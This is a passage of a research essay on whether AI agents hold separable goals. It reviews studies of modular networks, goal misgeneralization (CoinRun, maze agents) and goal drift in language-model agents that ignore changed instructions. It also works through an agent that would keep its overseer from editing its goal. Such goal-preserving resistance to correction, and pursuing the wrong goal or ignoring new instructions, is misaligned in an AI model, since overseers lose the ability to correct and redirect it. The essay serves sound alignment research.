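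The theorem excludes this agent because it would do badly at its goals, but an observer can only find that out by measuring its success. The method therefore cannot show that an agent has the goal it was given, because it assumes this from the start.

It makes a similar assumption about beliefs. An agent that wrongly believes its grip works half the time switches at 5, and the observer recovers 0.5. Richens and colleagues note that if the agent performs well by the standard of its own beliefs instead of the real world, the same procedure recovers what the agent believes. To find out whether a recovered model is true, someone has to check it, or the agent's performance, against the real environment.

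### Why new goals need less causal knowledge than new environments

Even a perfect set of transition probabilities leaves out some facts about how the environment works. Suppose a building has a lamp above an electric door. When the agent presses a button, there is an 80% chance that the lamp lights and the door unlocks, both within the same step. Otherwise neither happens. Two kinds of wiring could produce this:

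- The button turns on the lamp, and a light sensor unlocks the door.
- The button unlocks the door, and a contact in the lock turns on the lamp.

The transition probabilities are the same under either wiring, so the agent's best action for any goal involving the lamp, the door or both is also the same. The agent needs only those probabilities, and no set of goals in this building, however large, would require it to know which wiring is real.

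If someone removes the bulb, the button no longer unlocks the door with the first wiring, but still unlocks it 80% of the time with the second. An agent that must handle such changes needs to know whether the lamp controls the lock or the lock controls the lamp.

Richens and colleagues make this argument in general terms. Richens and Everitt had already proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Together, the two results imply that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent could therefore pass every possible test of zero-shot retasking in its own building and still lack the information it needs when part of the building changes.

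The gap concerns variables that change within the same step. Transition probabilities contain some causal knowledge, since they specify what each action causes. If the lamp lit one step before the door unlocked, we could also use them to tell whether the lock depends on the lamp. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent needs to pursue many goals well.

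## Does generalizing to new combinations require separate parts in the network?

The theorems about world models show what an observer can recover from an agent's choices, but not how the agent produces them. The best reason to expect a separate goal variable inside the agent is that it saves storage. With N goals and M environments, an agent that memorizes must store N × M solutions, one for each pairing. A factored agent stores one description per goal, one map per environment and a single procedure that works with all of them, or about N + M parts.

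With four objects and four buildings, the delivery agent needs either 16 routes, one per pair, or 8 parts, one for each object and building. With 100 of each, it needs 10,000 routes or 200 parts. A network with limited capacity that has to handle many pairs should therefore learn the factored solution, which also works for pairs the network never practised.

This argument assumes that training can find the factored solution, and that an agent must either memorize or factor. Both assumptions are doubtful.

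### Pressures that produce modules

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed in 2005 that varied goals can produce networks with separate parts, or *modules*. They used simulated evolution to design small logic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to detect when the first two inputs differed *and* the last two differed. Circuits that evolved towards this fixed goal had no clear modules. When the goal alternated between the "and" version and an "or" version, the circuits developed one module for each pair of inputs and another to combine the results, so little had to change when the goal switched.

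This resembles an agent whose errands change while its building stays the same, but the circuits had no goal input and had to evolve further to meet each new goal. The result suggests that varied goals favour modules, but not that every agent that accepts new goals must have them.

Under a fixed goal, modules tend to disappear. The forum post *Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization* quotes a biology textbook's explanation that many extra connections improve performance while breaking modularity, so an initially modular solution "rapidly evolves into one of many possible non-modular solutions".

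However, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) found in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* that noise can make a network develop separate parts. They trained a network with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on only one input. Ordinary training produced a network that mixed the inputs in its hidden layers and unmixed them at the end. Adding noise of a constant size to each unit made no difference, but when the noise grew with the unit's activity, the network developed four separate channels. Mixing now hurt performance, because a unit that carried an irrelevant input also passed on the noise that came with it. They got the same effect without noise by penalizing strong connections from highly active units.

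The number of training examples the network needed to find these channels grew exponentially with the number of inputs, because the network had to learn that each output did not depend on the other inputs. A factored solution can therefore require a lot of data to find even if it takes little space to store. If a designer built in the right pairing of inputs and outputs, the network could learn each function separately and avoid the exponential growth.

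### Weights, directions and steps

Researchers use "separate parts" for at least three different things.

| What is separate | In the delivery agent | How researchers can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The connections that find the lamp are not the ones that work out routes | Remove some connections and see which abilities survive |
| Directions | Changing the errand from the cup to the lamp shifts the network's activity in the same way in every building | Read the object from the activity with a weighted sum, then apply the shift and see what the agent does |
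| Steps | The agent first finds the object's location, then works out a route from the location alone | Replace the location and see whether the route changes to match |

A network layer's activity is a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. A "direction" is a consistent way for that point to move. Oh and colleagues trained their Minecraft agent to have separate directions by making the change from "visit" to "pick up" move the point the same way for every object.

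A network can have one kind of separation without the others. Directions can be separate even when all the weights are shared, because every weight can contribute to every direction. A network that runs the same layers repeatedly can use the same weights for two separate steps.

Separability in mechanism, in which a shared process reads the goal variable, is closest to separate steps. It does not require separate weights, and some separate weights, such as a different route-finder for each object, would be evidence against it.

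### Searching for separate weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed a way to search a trained network for the weights that do one subtask:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight an on-off switch, and train only the switches. Reward correct answers on the subtask, and penalize every weight left on.
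3. Test the remaining subnetwork on this subtask and on another.
4. Restore the full network, remove the subnetwork instead, and run both tests again.

If a subtask has its own weights, the subnetwork made of those weights can do that subtask but not the other one. Removing the subnetwork leaves a network that can do only the other subtask.

Csordás and colleagues first applied this to networks that either added or multiplied two numbers, depending on an extra input. Addition and multiplication used partly different weights, especially in the hidden layers. When the researchers reduced a simple feedforward network to its addition weights, it tended to add even when the extra input specified multiplication.

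They then trained networks to add one pair of numbers and then another, which arrived through different inputs. A single adder would have been enough, but the networks learned two. After the researchers removed the weights for the first pair, a feedforward network got only 20% of the first sums right but still got 94% of the second. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several time steps, the figures were 2% and 100%. Whether the networks shared weights depended more on where the inputs arrived than on how similar the operations were.

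Csordás and colleagues suspect that networks can't easily route information from different places into one module. Ordinary weights both move and transform information, which makes it hard to deliver two inputs to the same module in the same form.

Networks can also use different weights for different combinations of the same parts. In the SCAN benchmark, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In one experiment, networks were trained on every kind of command, then reduced to the weights needed for "jump" alone and for commands without "jump", such as "walk twice". If the networks used the same weights for "twice" with every verb, the reduced networks should also have handled "jump twice", but they did badly on combinations with "jump". In one network, the reduction had removed almost half of the final-layer weights for the jump action.

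Another of their experiments tests the role of limited capacity in the counting argument. A network learned to recognize handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. It shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of free ones, even though it could have relearned only its first layer for each task and reused the rest. Limited capacity encouraged sharing, as the counting argument predicts, but a network with spare capacity had little pressure to share.

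In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) found more evidence of separate parts. Their networks had to pick out which of four images broke a rule. In one version, the rule was that one shape had to be inside another and touching it. The odd image could fail either condition, so the researchers could search separately for an "inside" subnetwork and a "contact" subnetwork. They ran similar tests on sentence grammar.

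Many of the networks had subnetworks that mainly performed one subtask, and removing one of these subnetworks hurt performance on its subtask more than on the other. But one image network seemed to have a small module for contact, while its ability to judge the number of shapes was spread more widely. Pretraining made modules more consistent in language networks but had no clear benefit in image networks.

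Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so it might create an ability the network did not have. To check this, Lepori and colleagues repeated the search in networks with random weights. Three of the image results did not differ significantly from those of the random networks, but the rest did.

These two studies are compatible. A network can use different weights for different subtasks, as Lepori and colleagues often found, and still learn the same subtask twice, as Csordás and colleagues found. Neither study shows that separate weights cause a network to generalize to new combinations. Lepori and colleagues leave the connection between structure and generalization as an open question. They add that failure on a new combination does not rule out separate parts, since a system that represents colour and shape separately might still label a blue circle red if it is strongly biased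 toward red.

### When modules help a network generalize

If modules caused generalization, building them into a network should help it generalize. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) tested this mathematically using linear networks, which can compute only weighted sums of their inputs. This simplicity let them calculate how the networks change throughout training.

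One of their tasks has eight objects. Each has one of two sizes, one of two shapes, one of two colours and a unique index number. The network must produce some outputs that depend on the size, shape and colour, and others that are unique to each object. If it learns the property-based outputs from the properties alone, three suitably different objects are enough, and four randomly chosen objects have a 91% chance of including three such objects. It must see all eight if it uses the index numbers instead.

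An ordinary network always used a mixture of the two. Splitting the outputs between two modules helped only partly, because the module for the property-based outputs still received the index number. The network learned a fully systematic solution only when one module connected the properties to the property-based outputs and the other handled everything else. If any of the object-specific outputs went to the wrong module, the advantage disappeared.

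Nonlinear networks showed the same pattern. Given images of three handwritten digits, they had to identify each digit and the whole number, from 0 to 999. A network with shared layers had trouble identifying the digits in new numbers, because learning a separate label for every whole number interfered with learning the digits. A network with separate layers for the two tasks identified the digits almost perfectly.

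Jarvis and colleagues conclude that modules help when they match the structure of the data, which the designer must know or the network must discover. Their proof that ordinary networks are never fully systematic covers only one family of tasks. They also treat any reliance on the index number as a failure, so a network could generalize fairly well and still not count as fully systematic.

Even a network with well-chosen modules needs the right training tasks to generalize to new combinations. *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) studied a "student" network that learns from a "teacher" made of modules. Suppose the teacher has six modules and each training task mixes two of them. Training on mixtures of 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6 covers every module, but the student can still fail when a task mixes 1 and 6. No training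 task links the first three modules to the last three, so the student may learn two sets of modules that don't work together. Adding mixtures of 3 and 4 solves the problem.

Three randomly chosen tasks of each of these five kinds are then enough for the student to handle every mixture of the six modules. In general, the number of training tasks needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules, even though the number of combinations grows exponentially. Qian and colleagues found that the data requirement grows exponentially, but their network had to discover a modular design, whereas Schug's student starts with one. Schug's proof also assumes unlimited examples of each task.

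Under these conditions, Schug and colleagues prove that the student generalizes to all combinations if and only if it has recovered the teacher's modules, up to a linear mixing. This result comes closest to the claim that generalization requires parts, but the student already has the right number of slots for the modules. With more slots than training tasks, it could fit every training task by storing a separate solution for each, without learning their common structure. The student also infers each new task from examples instead of being retasked through a goal input.

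Outside such conditions, a network with suitable modules can still learn the wrong function. Qian and colleagues built a network that processed two inputs separately before combining them. They trained it on a bell-shaped function, using only points where both inputs had the same sign. On points with opposite signs, it usually did as well as in training, while two networks without separate channels did much worse. Yet about two or three out of 20 training runs of the modular network produced a different function, which fitted the training points but was wrong elsewhere. (This test used modules that the researchers had built in, so it does not show that the modules produced by noise improve generalization.)

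### Generalizing by adding up scores

Some networks can handle new combinations without built-in modules. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) show mathematically how this works for *kernel models*, which have fixed internal features and learn only how much weight to give each one. Kernel models approximate the behaviour of some very wide neural networks.

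If every input has two parts, such as a building and an object, the model's output for a new pair is the sum of two numbers, one for the building and one for the object. If inputs have three or more parts, the sum can also include numbers for smaller combinations of parts that occurred in training. The theorem assumes that two inputs are similar only to the extent that they share parts.

Suppose the delivery agent receives only a building's number and an object's name. It stores one score for each building and one for each object, adds the two, and turns left if the sum is positive. If the key is on the left in every building and the lamp on the right, the agent can generalize perfectly by giving the key a positive score and the lamp a negative one. It stores the N + M numbers of the counting argument, but it has neither a map nor a destination. It is an example of the unfactored network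 that four successes on held-out pairs could barely distinguish from a factored one.

The method fails if the second building is a mirror image of the first:

| | Key | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| First building | Left (+1) | Right (−1) |
| Second building | Right (−1) | Left (held out) |

The scores 0 for the first building, −2 for the second, +1 for the key and −1 for the lamp fit all three training pairs. For the held-out pair, the scores add up to −3, so the agent turns right, away from the lamp. Other scores that fit the three pairs give the same total. If the model also memorizes something about each training pair, the total for the held-out pair is closer to zero but still negative.

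Memorization also causes errors on tasks that addition can solve. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained a model to add two numbers between −4 and 4, using only pairs that included a zero. In one version, where the features represented each number twice as strongly as the pair, the model's answers to new sums were two-thirds of the correct value. For 3 + 4, it would answer about 4.7. The model ties part of each training answer to the specific pair of numbers, and that part is missing for a new pair. If training includes all pairs containing −1, 0 or 1, the answer for 3 + 4 rises to 6.

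A correlation in the training data can be more damaging. In another task, a context signal indicated which of two features determined the answer. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted the right answer for two-thirds of the training examples. Some models relied on it instead of learning to use the features, and they got every held-out example wrong. These models behaved like the robots that recognized a scene and repeated the task that usually went with it.

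Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar patterns in three kinds of image-recognition network. When trained to add, these networks underestimated new sums, and a formula that added up scores for familiar parts closely predicted their outputs. On the context task, they did better than chance in the easier versions and worse than chance in the hardest. The theory does not cover everything neural networks can do, because most networks change their internal features during training. But it shows that a model can succeed on new combinations without first finding a target and then planning how to reach it.

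### Larger networks and readable parts

Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug reported in *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (2025) that ordinary networks also generalize better to new combinations when they are larger and have more training data. The training tasks had to cover the range of possible tasks well enough, but the networks did not need built-in modules. When a network generalized, the researchers could identify the parts of its task from a weighted sum of its internal activity.

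This makes the counting argument less convincing. Larger networks have more room to memorize, so limited capacity cannot explain why they generalize better. The researchers also proved that an ordinary network can represent a broad class of modular tasks, and that the number of neurons it needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules. A network can therefore be as efficient as a factored solution without having a separate group of weights for each part.

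Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also appear to reuse parts in this way. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* examines multi-head attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of their input. For each pair of positions in the input, a short internal code specifies what operation attention performs. This code predicted which subtasks a transformer was performing, even on combinations it had never encountered. The same weights can therefore perform different operations, depending on a code that changes with the input.

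These results support separate directions in a network's activity more than separate weights. However, reading a part of the task from that activity is weaker evidence than it may appear. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory, a network with random weights already represents each part of its input to some extent, so an analyst could read the parts before training. Reading them is more informative when the task description does not already list them, but only changing the activity can show whether the network uses them.

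### Identical outputs from different networks

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues argued in 2025 that two networks can produce the same outputs but be organized very differently inside. They compared small networks that each draw one picture by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the others with standard methods to reproduce the same pictures.

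In the Picbreeder network for a picture of a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth without changing the rest of the skull. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that did not correspond to any feature of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization *fractured* and *entangled*, and suggest that it may also be common in large networks.

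The comparison shows that networks with the same outputs can have different internals, but it is weak evidence about goal-conditioned agents. Each trained network had to produce only one picture, so nothing in its training rewarded treating the mouth as a unit. An agent trained on many goals has to produce different behaviour from the same weights, so its training is more likely to favour reusing parts.

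Qian and colleagues give a simpler example that does involve several tasks. In a modular network, the first output might depend only on the first input:

y₁ = f(x₁)

Another network might compute

y₁ = f(x₁) + g(x₂, x₃, x₄)

where g consists of contributions that cancel out to zero. The two networks give the same answer for every input, so no ordinary test of their behaviour can tell them apart. But noise inside the second network disturbs the cancellation, and the irrelevant inputs then affect its answer. In their experiments, networks trained with the penalty that encourages modules coped better with internal noise than networks trained with a standard penalty, once they had enough training data to become modular.

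Kumar and colleagues changed individual weights, and Qian and colleagues added noise to the activity. Both had to disturb the inside of a network to reveal a difference that had not been visible in its outputs.

### Which kind of separation the behaviour favours

Success on new combinations is weak evidence about whether a network has separate weights. Networks can generalize without built-in modules, and separate weights may hold several copies of the same function. Success is better evidence of separate directions, because a network that responds consistently to "lamp" in many buildings probably represents the lamp in a similar way in each. But an agent that only adds up scores can also have separate directions.

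The case for separate steps depends on the task. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) illustrates how steps can guarantee success. A network receives three digits, each 0 or 1, and must determine whether the number of ones is odd. It trains on six of the eight possible inputs and is tested on the other two, 100 and 110.

Suppose the network first compares the first two digits and passes on only "same" or "different", and a second step combines this with the third digit. For 100, the second step receives "different" and 0, as it did for 010 in training, so it gives the right answer. If the first step instead passed on different signals for 10 and 01, the second step would receive a new combination for 100, and training would not have determined its answer. So the intermediate result has to keep what the next step needs and discard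 everything else.

Li proves that steps of this kind are sufficient for generalization and, under further assumptions, necessary. The necessity proof assumes that every input a step receives in testing is one it also received in training, or an equivalent condition. Li then treats the network's own steps as the correct ones, so the proof doesn't show that they match the steps a person would expect, such as finding an object and then planning a route. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) makes a related distinction for language models between learning reusable modules and connecting them correctly in new combinations.

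The mirror-image buildings can test the delivery agent if its only inputs are the building's number and the object's name. An agent that adds up scores will turn the wrong way for the held-out lamp, but one that first finds the lamp's location and then follows a route learned from other errands will turn the right way. Consistent success on many held-out pairs of building and object would favour separate steps over added scores. Locking a door on the usual route would then test whether the second agent plans its routes or replays stored ones.

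## Does an agent that obeys a stated goal have that goal?

Suppose the delivery agent passes every test. When told to fetch the cup, it brings the cup, even in the mirror-image building and even when someone has locked a door on its route. This behaviour doesn't establish that the agent now has the goal of getting the cup to the desk, though it is natural to say so. An order could affect an agent in at least three different ways that all produce the same behaviour as long as the orders are clear.

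### Three obedient agents

The *adopter* copies each order into its own goal. After the order "cup", its goal is for a cup to be on the desk.

The *servant* has one fixed goal, which is for the customer to get what they want. It treats the word "cup" as a fact about the customer, much as it treats the floor plan as a fact about the building.

The *habit-follower* has a collection of conditional routines, such as "if the order contains 'cup', approach cup-shaped things" and "if a door is locked, try the next one", but no goal that covers a whole errand. Routines this general can succeed on many held-out goals.

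| Situation | Adopter | Servant | Habit-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are two cups, and one is cracked | Brings the nearer one | Asks, or brings the one the customer would prefer | Brings the one it comes across first |
| A fault changes "cup" to "book" | Brings the book | Brings the book, unless it has other evidence of what the customer wants | Brings the book |
| The agent can edit its own order | Leaves the order alone and has a reason to stop others changing it | Leaves the order alone and accepts the customer's changes | Does whatever its routines happen to produce |

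With the two cups, suppose the servant has a 60% chance of guessing which one the customer means. A correct delivery scores 1, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Asking first scores 0.9 and guessing scores 0.6 on average, so the servant asks. The adopter has no reason to ask, because either cup satisfies "cup on the desk".

When an agent asks a clarifying question, that is only weak evidence that it aims to serve the person instructing it, because it may be asking out of habit. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When they gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" It would be stronger evidence if an agent asked only when the answer would change what it does.

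The corrupted order distinguishes the servant from the adopter only if other evidence contradicts it. If the customer is holding a teapot, the servant might suspect that the order is wrong and bring the cup, while the adopter still brings the book as skillfully as usual.

The last row of the table matters most for safety. Suppose the order appears on a terminal that the agent can type on. If the adopter changed "cup" to "key", its goal would become fetching the key, and the cup would never arrive. An adopter that foresees this leaves the order alone, but it also has a reason to keep the customer away from the terminal. The servant has no such reason, because a new order from the customer gives it better information about what the customer wants.

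Training may not produce either of these agents. It usually keeps the order fixed throughout an attempt and rewards the agent when the outcome matches the order. We can describe this as training on a single goal by including the order g in the state, which becomes (s, g). One reward function then covers every errand, giving 1 if the object named by g is on the desk and 0 otherwise. The agent learns the same values under either description.

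The descriptions imply different behavior when the agent can change g. If the cup is 20 steps from delivery and the key is 10, an agent that is beside the terminal and has the goal "make the desk match the order" can raise its expected return from about 0.12 to about 0.35 by typing "key". Training on fixed orders gives no evidence about whether an agent would do this. The experiments with SIMA and π0.5 don't either, because neither agent could edit its instructions.

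### Working out the goal from rewards

Some agents have no goal input at all. In *task inference*, an agent works out from experience which goal is being rewarded.

Suppose the customer wants the same object all day but never says which. The agent receives a reward 80% of the time when it brings the right object and 10% of the time when it brings a wrong one. Its history h consists of its deliveries and their rewards. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each goal is

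p(g | h) ∝ p(g) × p(r₁ | a₁, g) × p(r₂ | a₂, g) × …

where aᵢ is the object it delivered and rᵢ is the reward it received. The transition probabilities drop out because they are the same for every goal. If the agent brings the cup without reward and then the key with one, its beliefs change as follows:

| | Cup | Book | Key | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After no reward for the cup | 7% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
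| After a reward for the key | 2% | 10% | 78% | 10% |

The agent can then choose the action with the highest expected value, averaged over the possible goals:

Q(h, a) = Σ p(g | h) Q(s, a, g)

At the junction from the successor-feature example, going left found the key with probability 0.9 and the lamp with probability 0.1, while going right gave 0.2 and 0.8. If the agent is 70% sure that the customer wants the key and otherwise expects the lamp, going left is worth 0.66 and going right 0.38. The agent's beliefs have taken the place of the goal input. (This rule leaves out the value of learning more. A fully optimal agent might deliver the lamp partly to find out whether the customer wants it.)

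A network can learn to do something like this without anyone programming the formula. RL², a method that Yan Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains a recurrent network on many tasks. The network receives its previous action and reward as inputs, and its memory carries over from one attempt at a task to the next. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new task only by updating its memory.

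In 2020, Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues compared networks trained this way with exact Bayesian learners. The two behaved almost identically on simple prediction and gambling tasks, and each could approximately simulate the other's internal states.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) used the same approach on a huge range of generated tasks in a 3D world, with a transformer as its memory. It adapted to held-out tasks within a few attempts, about as quickly as people do. The agent received a description of its goal, but its designers often hid the rules for how objects combine. It is therefore better evidence that a network can infer dynamics than that it can infer goals.

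### A goal variable that nobody designed

An internal goal variable in an agent that infers its task would be stronger evidence of separable goals than a goal input is. Designers build the goal input into a universal value function approximator, so its presence doesn't show what training produced. They don't build a place to represent a goal such as "key" into an RL² network. If the network's memory contained a variable that changed with the rewards, kept its meaning in every building and redirected the agent when overwritten, training would have produced the separation without designers building it in.

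But we might also expect the opposite, because correct inference can require an agent to combine its beliefs about goals and dynamics. Suppose the agent sends objects to a customer through a chute that either works or loses everything put into it. The customer wants either the cup or the book, and all four combinations are equally likely. The agent sends the cup and receives no reward.

This rules out only the combination in which the customer wants the cup and the chute works. The other three are now equally likely, so there is a one-in-three chance that the customer wants the cup and a one-in-three chance that the chute works. If the agent stored these as two independent beliefs, it would assign a one-in-nine chance to the combination it has just ruled out. It needs a joint belief about the goal and the chute. An analyst who looked for a separate goal variable might not find one, even though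 the agent was reasoning perfectly.

An agent can also appear to infer its goal when it is only following a habit. If rewards are perfectly reliable, an agent that tries each object in turn and repeats whatever earned a reward finds the right object as quickly as one that uses Bayes' rule. Unreliable rewards make a better test, because after one missed reward the habitual agent abandons an object that the Bayesian agent might still favour.

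Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, a partner bot demonstrated the correct order. When the researchers substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed the new bot too, even though it could observe that its rewards were negative.

An exact learner would soon have stopped copying its partner. It might have started out thinking there was only a one-in-a-million chance that the partner was misleading. Even then, if each penalty were 100 times as likely with a misleading partner, four penalties would have raised the odds that the partner was misleading to about 100 to 1. The trained agent had apparently learned to copy its partner and to give its own rewards little weight.

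### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

An agent with no goal input can also take its goal from the scene. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They trained the agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels where the coin was in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

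If we treat training as inference about the goal, the original training levels gave no evidence for "reach the coin" over "reach the right-hand end", because every level fitted both equally well. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably in the tests, and randomizing a larger share of levels improved this further.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by three conditions in the new setting:

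- The model has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with that goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

A model counts as capable of a task if brief further training or a suitable prompt would make it do the task well. This definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally, so a model that acts out of habit can meet it.

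Langosco and colleagues use Bayes' rule in their definition to estimate which reward function explains an agent's behaviour. The result is an observer's beliefs about the agent's goal, whereas p(g | h) above is the agent's beliefs about its task.

Even an observer may have trouble assigning a single goal to the CoinRun agent. It had a policy, which chose its actions, and a value network, which had guided the policy's training. The value network gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change them. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, the policy kept moving it right in all 114 cases. The policy and the value network had learned different goals, and neither goal was the coin.

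Separating goals from world knowledge would not prevent this kind of failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a planner whose internal reward model is biased. A better model of the environment can make the failure worse, because the planner then pursues the wrong goal more competently.

### Training where the goals differ

An ideal reasoner would reject "reach the right-hand end" as the goal after seeing one misplaced coin. Ordinary training is less sensitive because it rewards average performance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) analyses this with a mouse that should find cheese but could learn to run to the corner of the maze where the cheese usually is.

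Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 2% of mazes, and running to the corner in those mazes gives the mouse a return 0.8 below the best possible. This shortfall, called *regret*, averages only 0.016 across all mazes, so a training process that stops within 0.02 of the best average return could leave the mouse running to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if mazes that distinguish the two goals are rare enough, a policy can be nearly optimal in training and still pursue the wrong goal afterwards.

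To fix this, the researchers minimize the largest expected regret instead of the average. An adversary chooses the training mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps presenting mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, and the regret is 0.8 instead of 0.016. The researchers prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its return after deployment is within that same margin of the best possible, however common the distinguishing mazes become.

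The guarantee holds only for situations the adversary can generate, and only if the reward is correct in each of them. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

The proof concerns only the returns a policy earns, and a mouse with no internal goal variable could earn those returns. The remedy can therefore correct which goal an agent pursues without making that goal separable.

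### The scene as a hidden instruction

Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, trained agents in a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice was "often inexplicable". The researchers propose that subtle features of the environment act as a goal input.

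We can write such a policy as π(a | s, g(s)), where the scene determines the goal. On this reading, the layout of a CoinRun level acts as the instruction "go right", much as a familiar scene prompted robot models to repeat an old task. But some choice of g(s) will fit almost any behaviour after the fact, so the proposal explains something only if researchers can predict which features will select which goal.

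People might not notice those features. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looked like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this in a simpler maze with 100 agents that differed only in their random training seed. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line and others the gem, although most could navigate well. Computer images represent yellow as a mixture of red and green, and the researchers conclude that each agent had arbitrarily learned to detect the line through one of these colour channels. This explained much of the variation among agents, but not all of it.

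Some preferences are more predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes to reach either one object or two different objects in successive stages. They then gave each agent a choice between every possible pair from a set of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never encountered. Training did not require these choices to be consistent.

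To measure consistency, they gave each object a score, so that the probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. For example, if an agent chooses a cross over a ring 82% of the time and the ring over a plus sign 73% of the time, it should choose the cross over the plus sign about 92% of the time. When they fitted the scores to some of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

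The agents' preferences also depended on their training histories. Agents still favored features of the first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the training order could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young could predict much of this with a model that simulates how a few preference variables change during training.

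These results suggest that an agent can have fairly coherent preferences without receiving a goal, and that later training may not erase them. They don't show that the agent has a goal variable or plans how to get what it prefers. An agent with only a strong habit of moving toward crosses and a weaker habit of moving toward red things would also produce consistent scores.

### Goals given in a prompt

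Language-model agents usually receive their goal at the start, as text in a system prompt. Everything that happens afterwards adds text to the same input, so the goal becomes a shrinking part of what the model reads. *Goal drift* is the tendency of such an agent to depart from its original goal over time.

In their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions, and each stock served only one of these goals. The agent then received emails and news reports that pressured it towards the other goal but contained no order to switch. If an agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that served its assigned goal without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

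When the prompt only stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift fell significantly when the prompt also told the agent to ignore everything except its goal.

In another test, the agent had to pursue profits temporarily, then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold.

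To find the cause, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with an equally long stretch of meaningless text. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the prompt wasn't the main problem. When they instead replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense, agents increasingly failed to return to their task as the number of nonsense replies grew. This suggests that agents were copying patterns from their own history, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes a similar result from a simulated vending-machine business, where an agent's breakdowns had no clear connection to how full its context window was.

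An agent can also appear to pursue a goal when it is only copying its earlier actions. Arike and colleagues point out that an agent under pressure can stick to its goal by repeating its first few trades. An agent that only follows habit could therefore get a perfect score in that test, so the test in which the goal requires new behaviour is more informative.

Newer models drift much less under the original pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model tested except GPT-4o mini. But when other models took over a portfolio from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, some continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 avoided this consistently across versions of the test.

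The same researchers also ran a test close to zero-shot retasking. After the agent had pursued profits for 15 steps, they changed the goal in its system prompt to reducing emissions but left its history in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. So for some models, a history of pursuing one goal outweighed an explicit instruction to pursue another.

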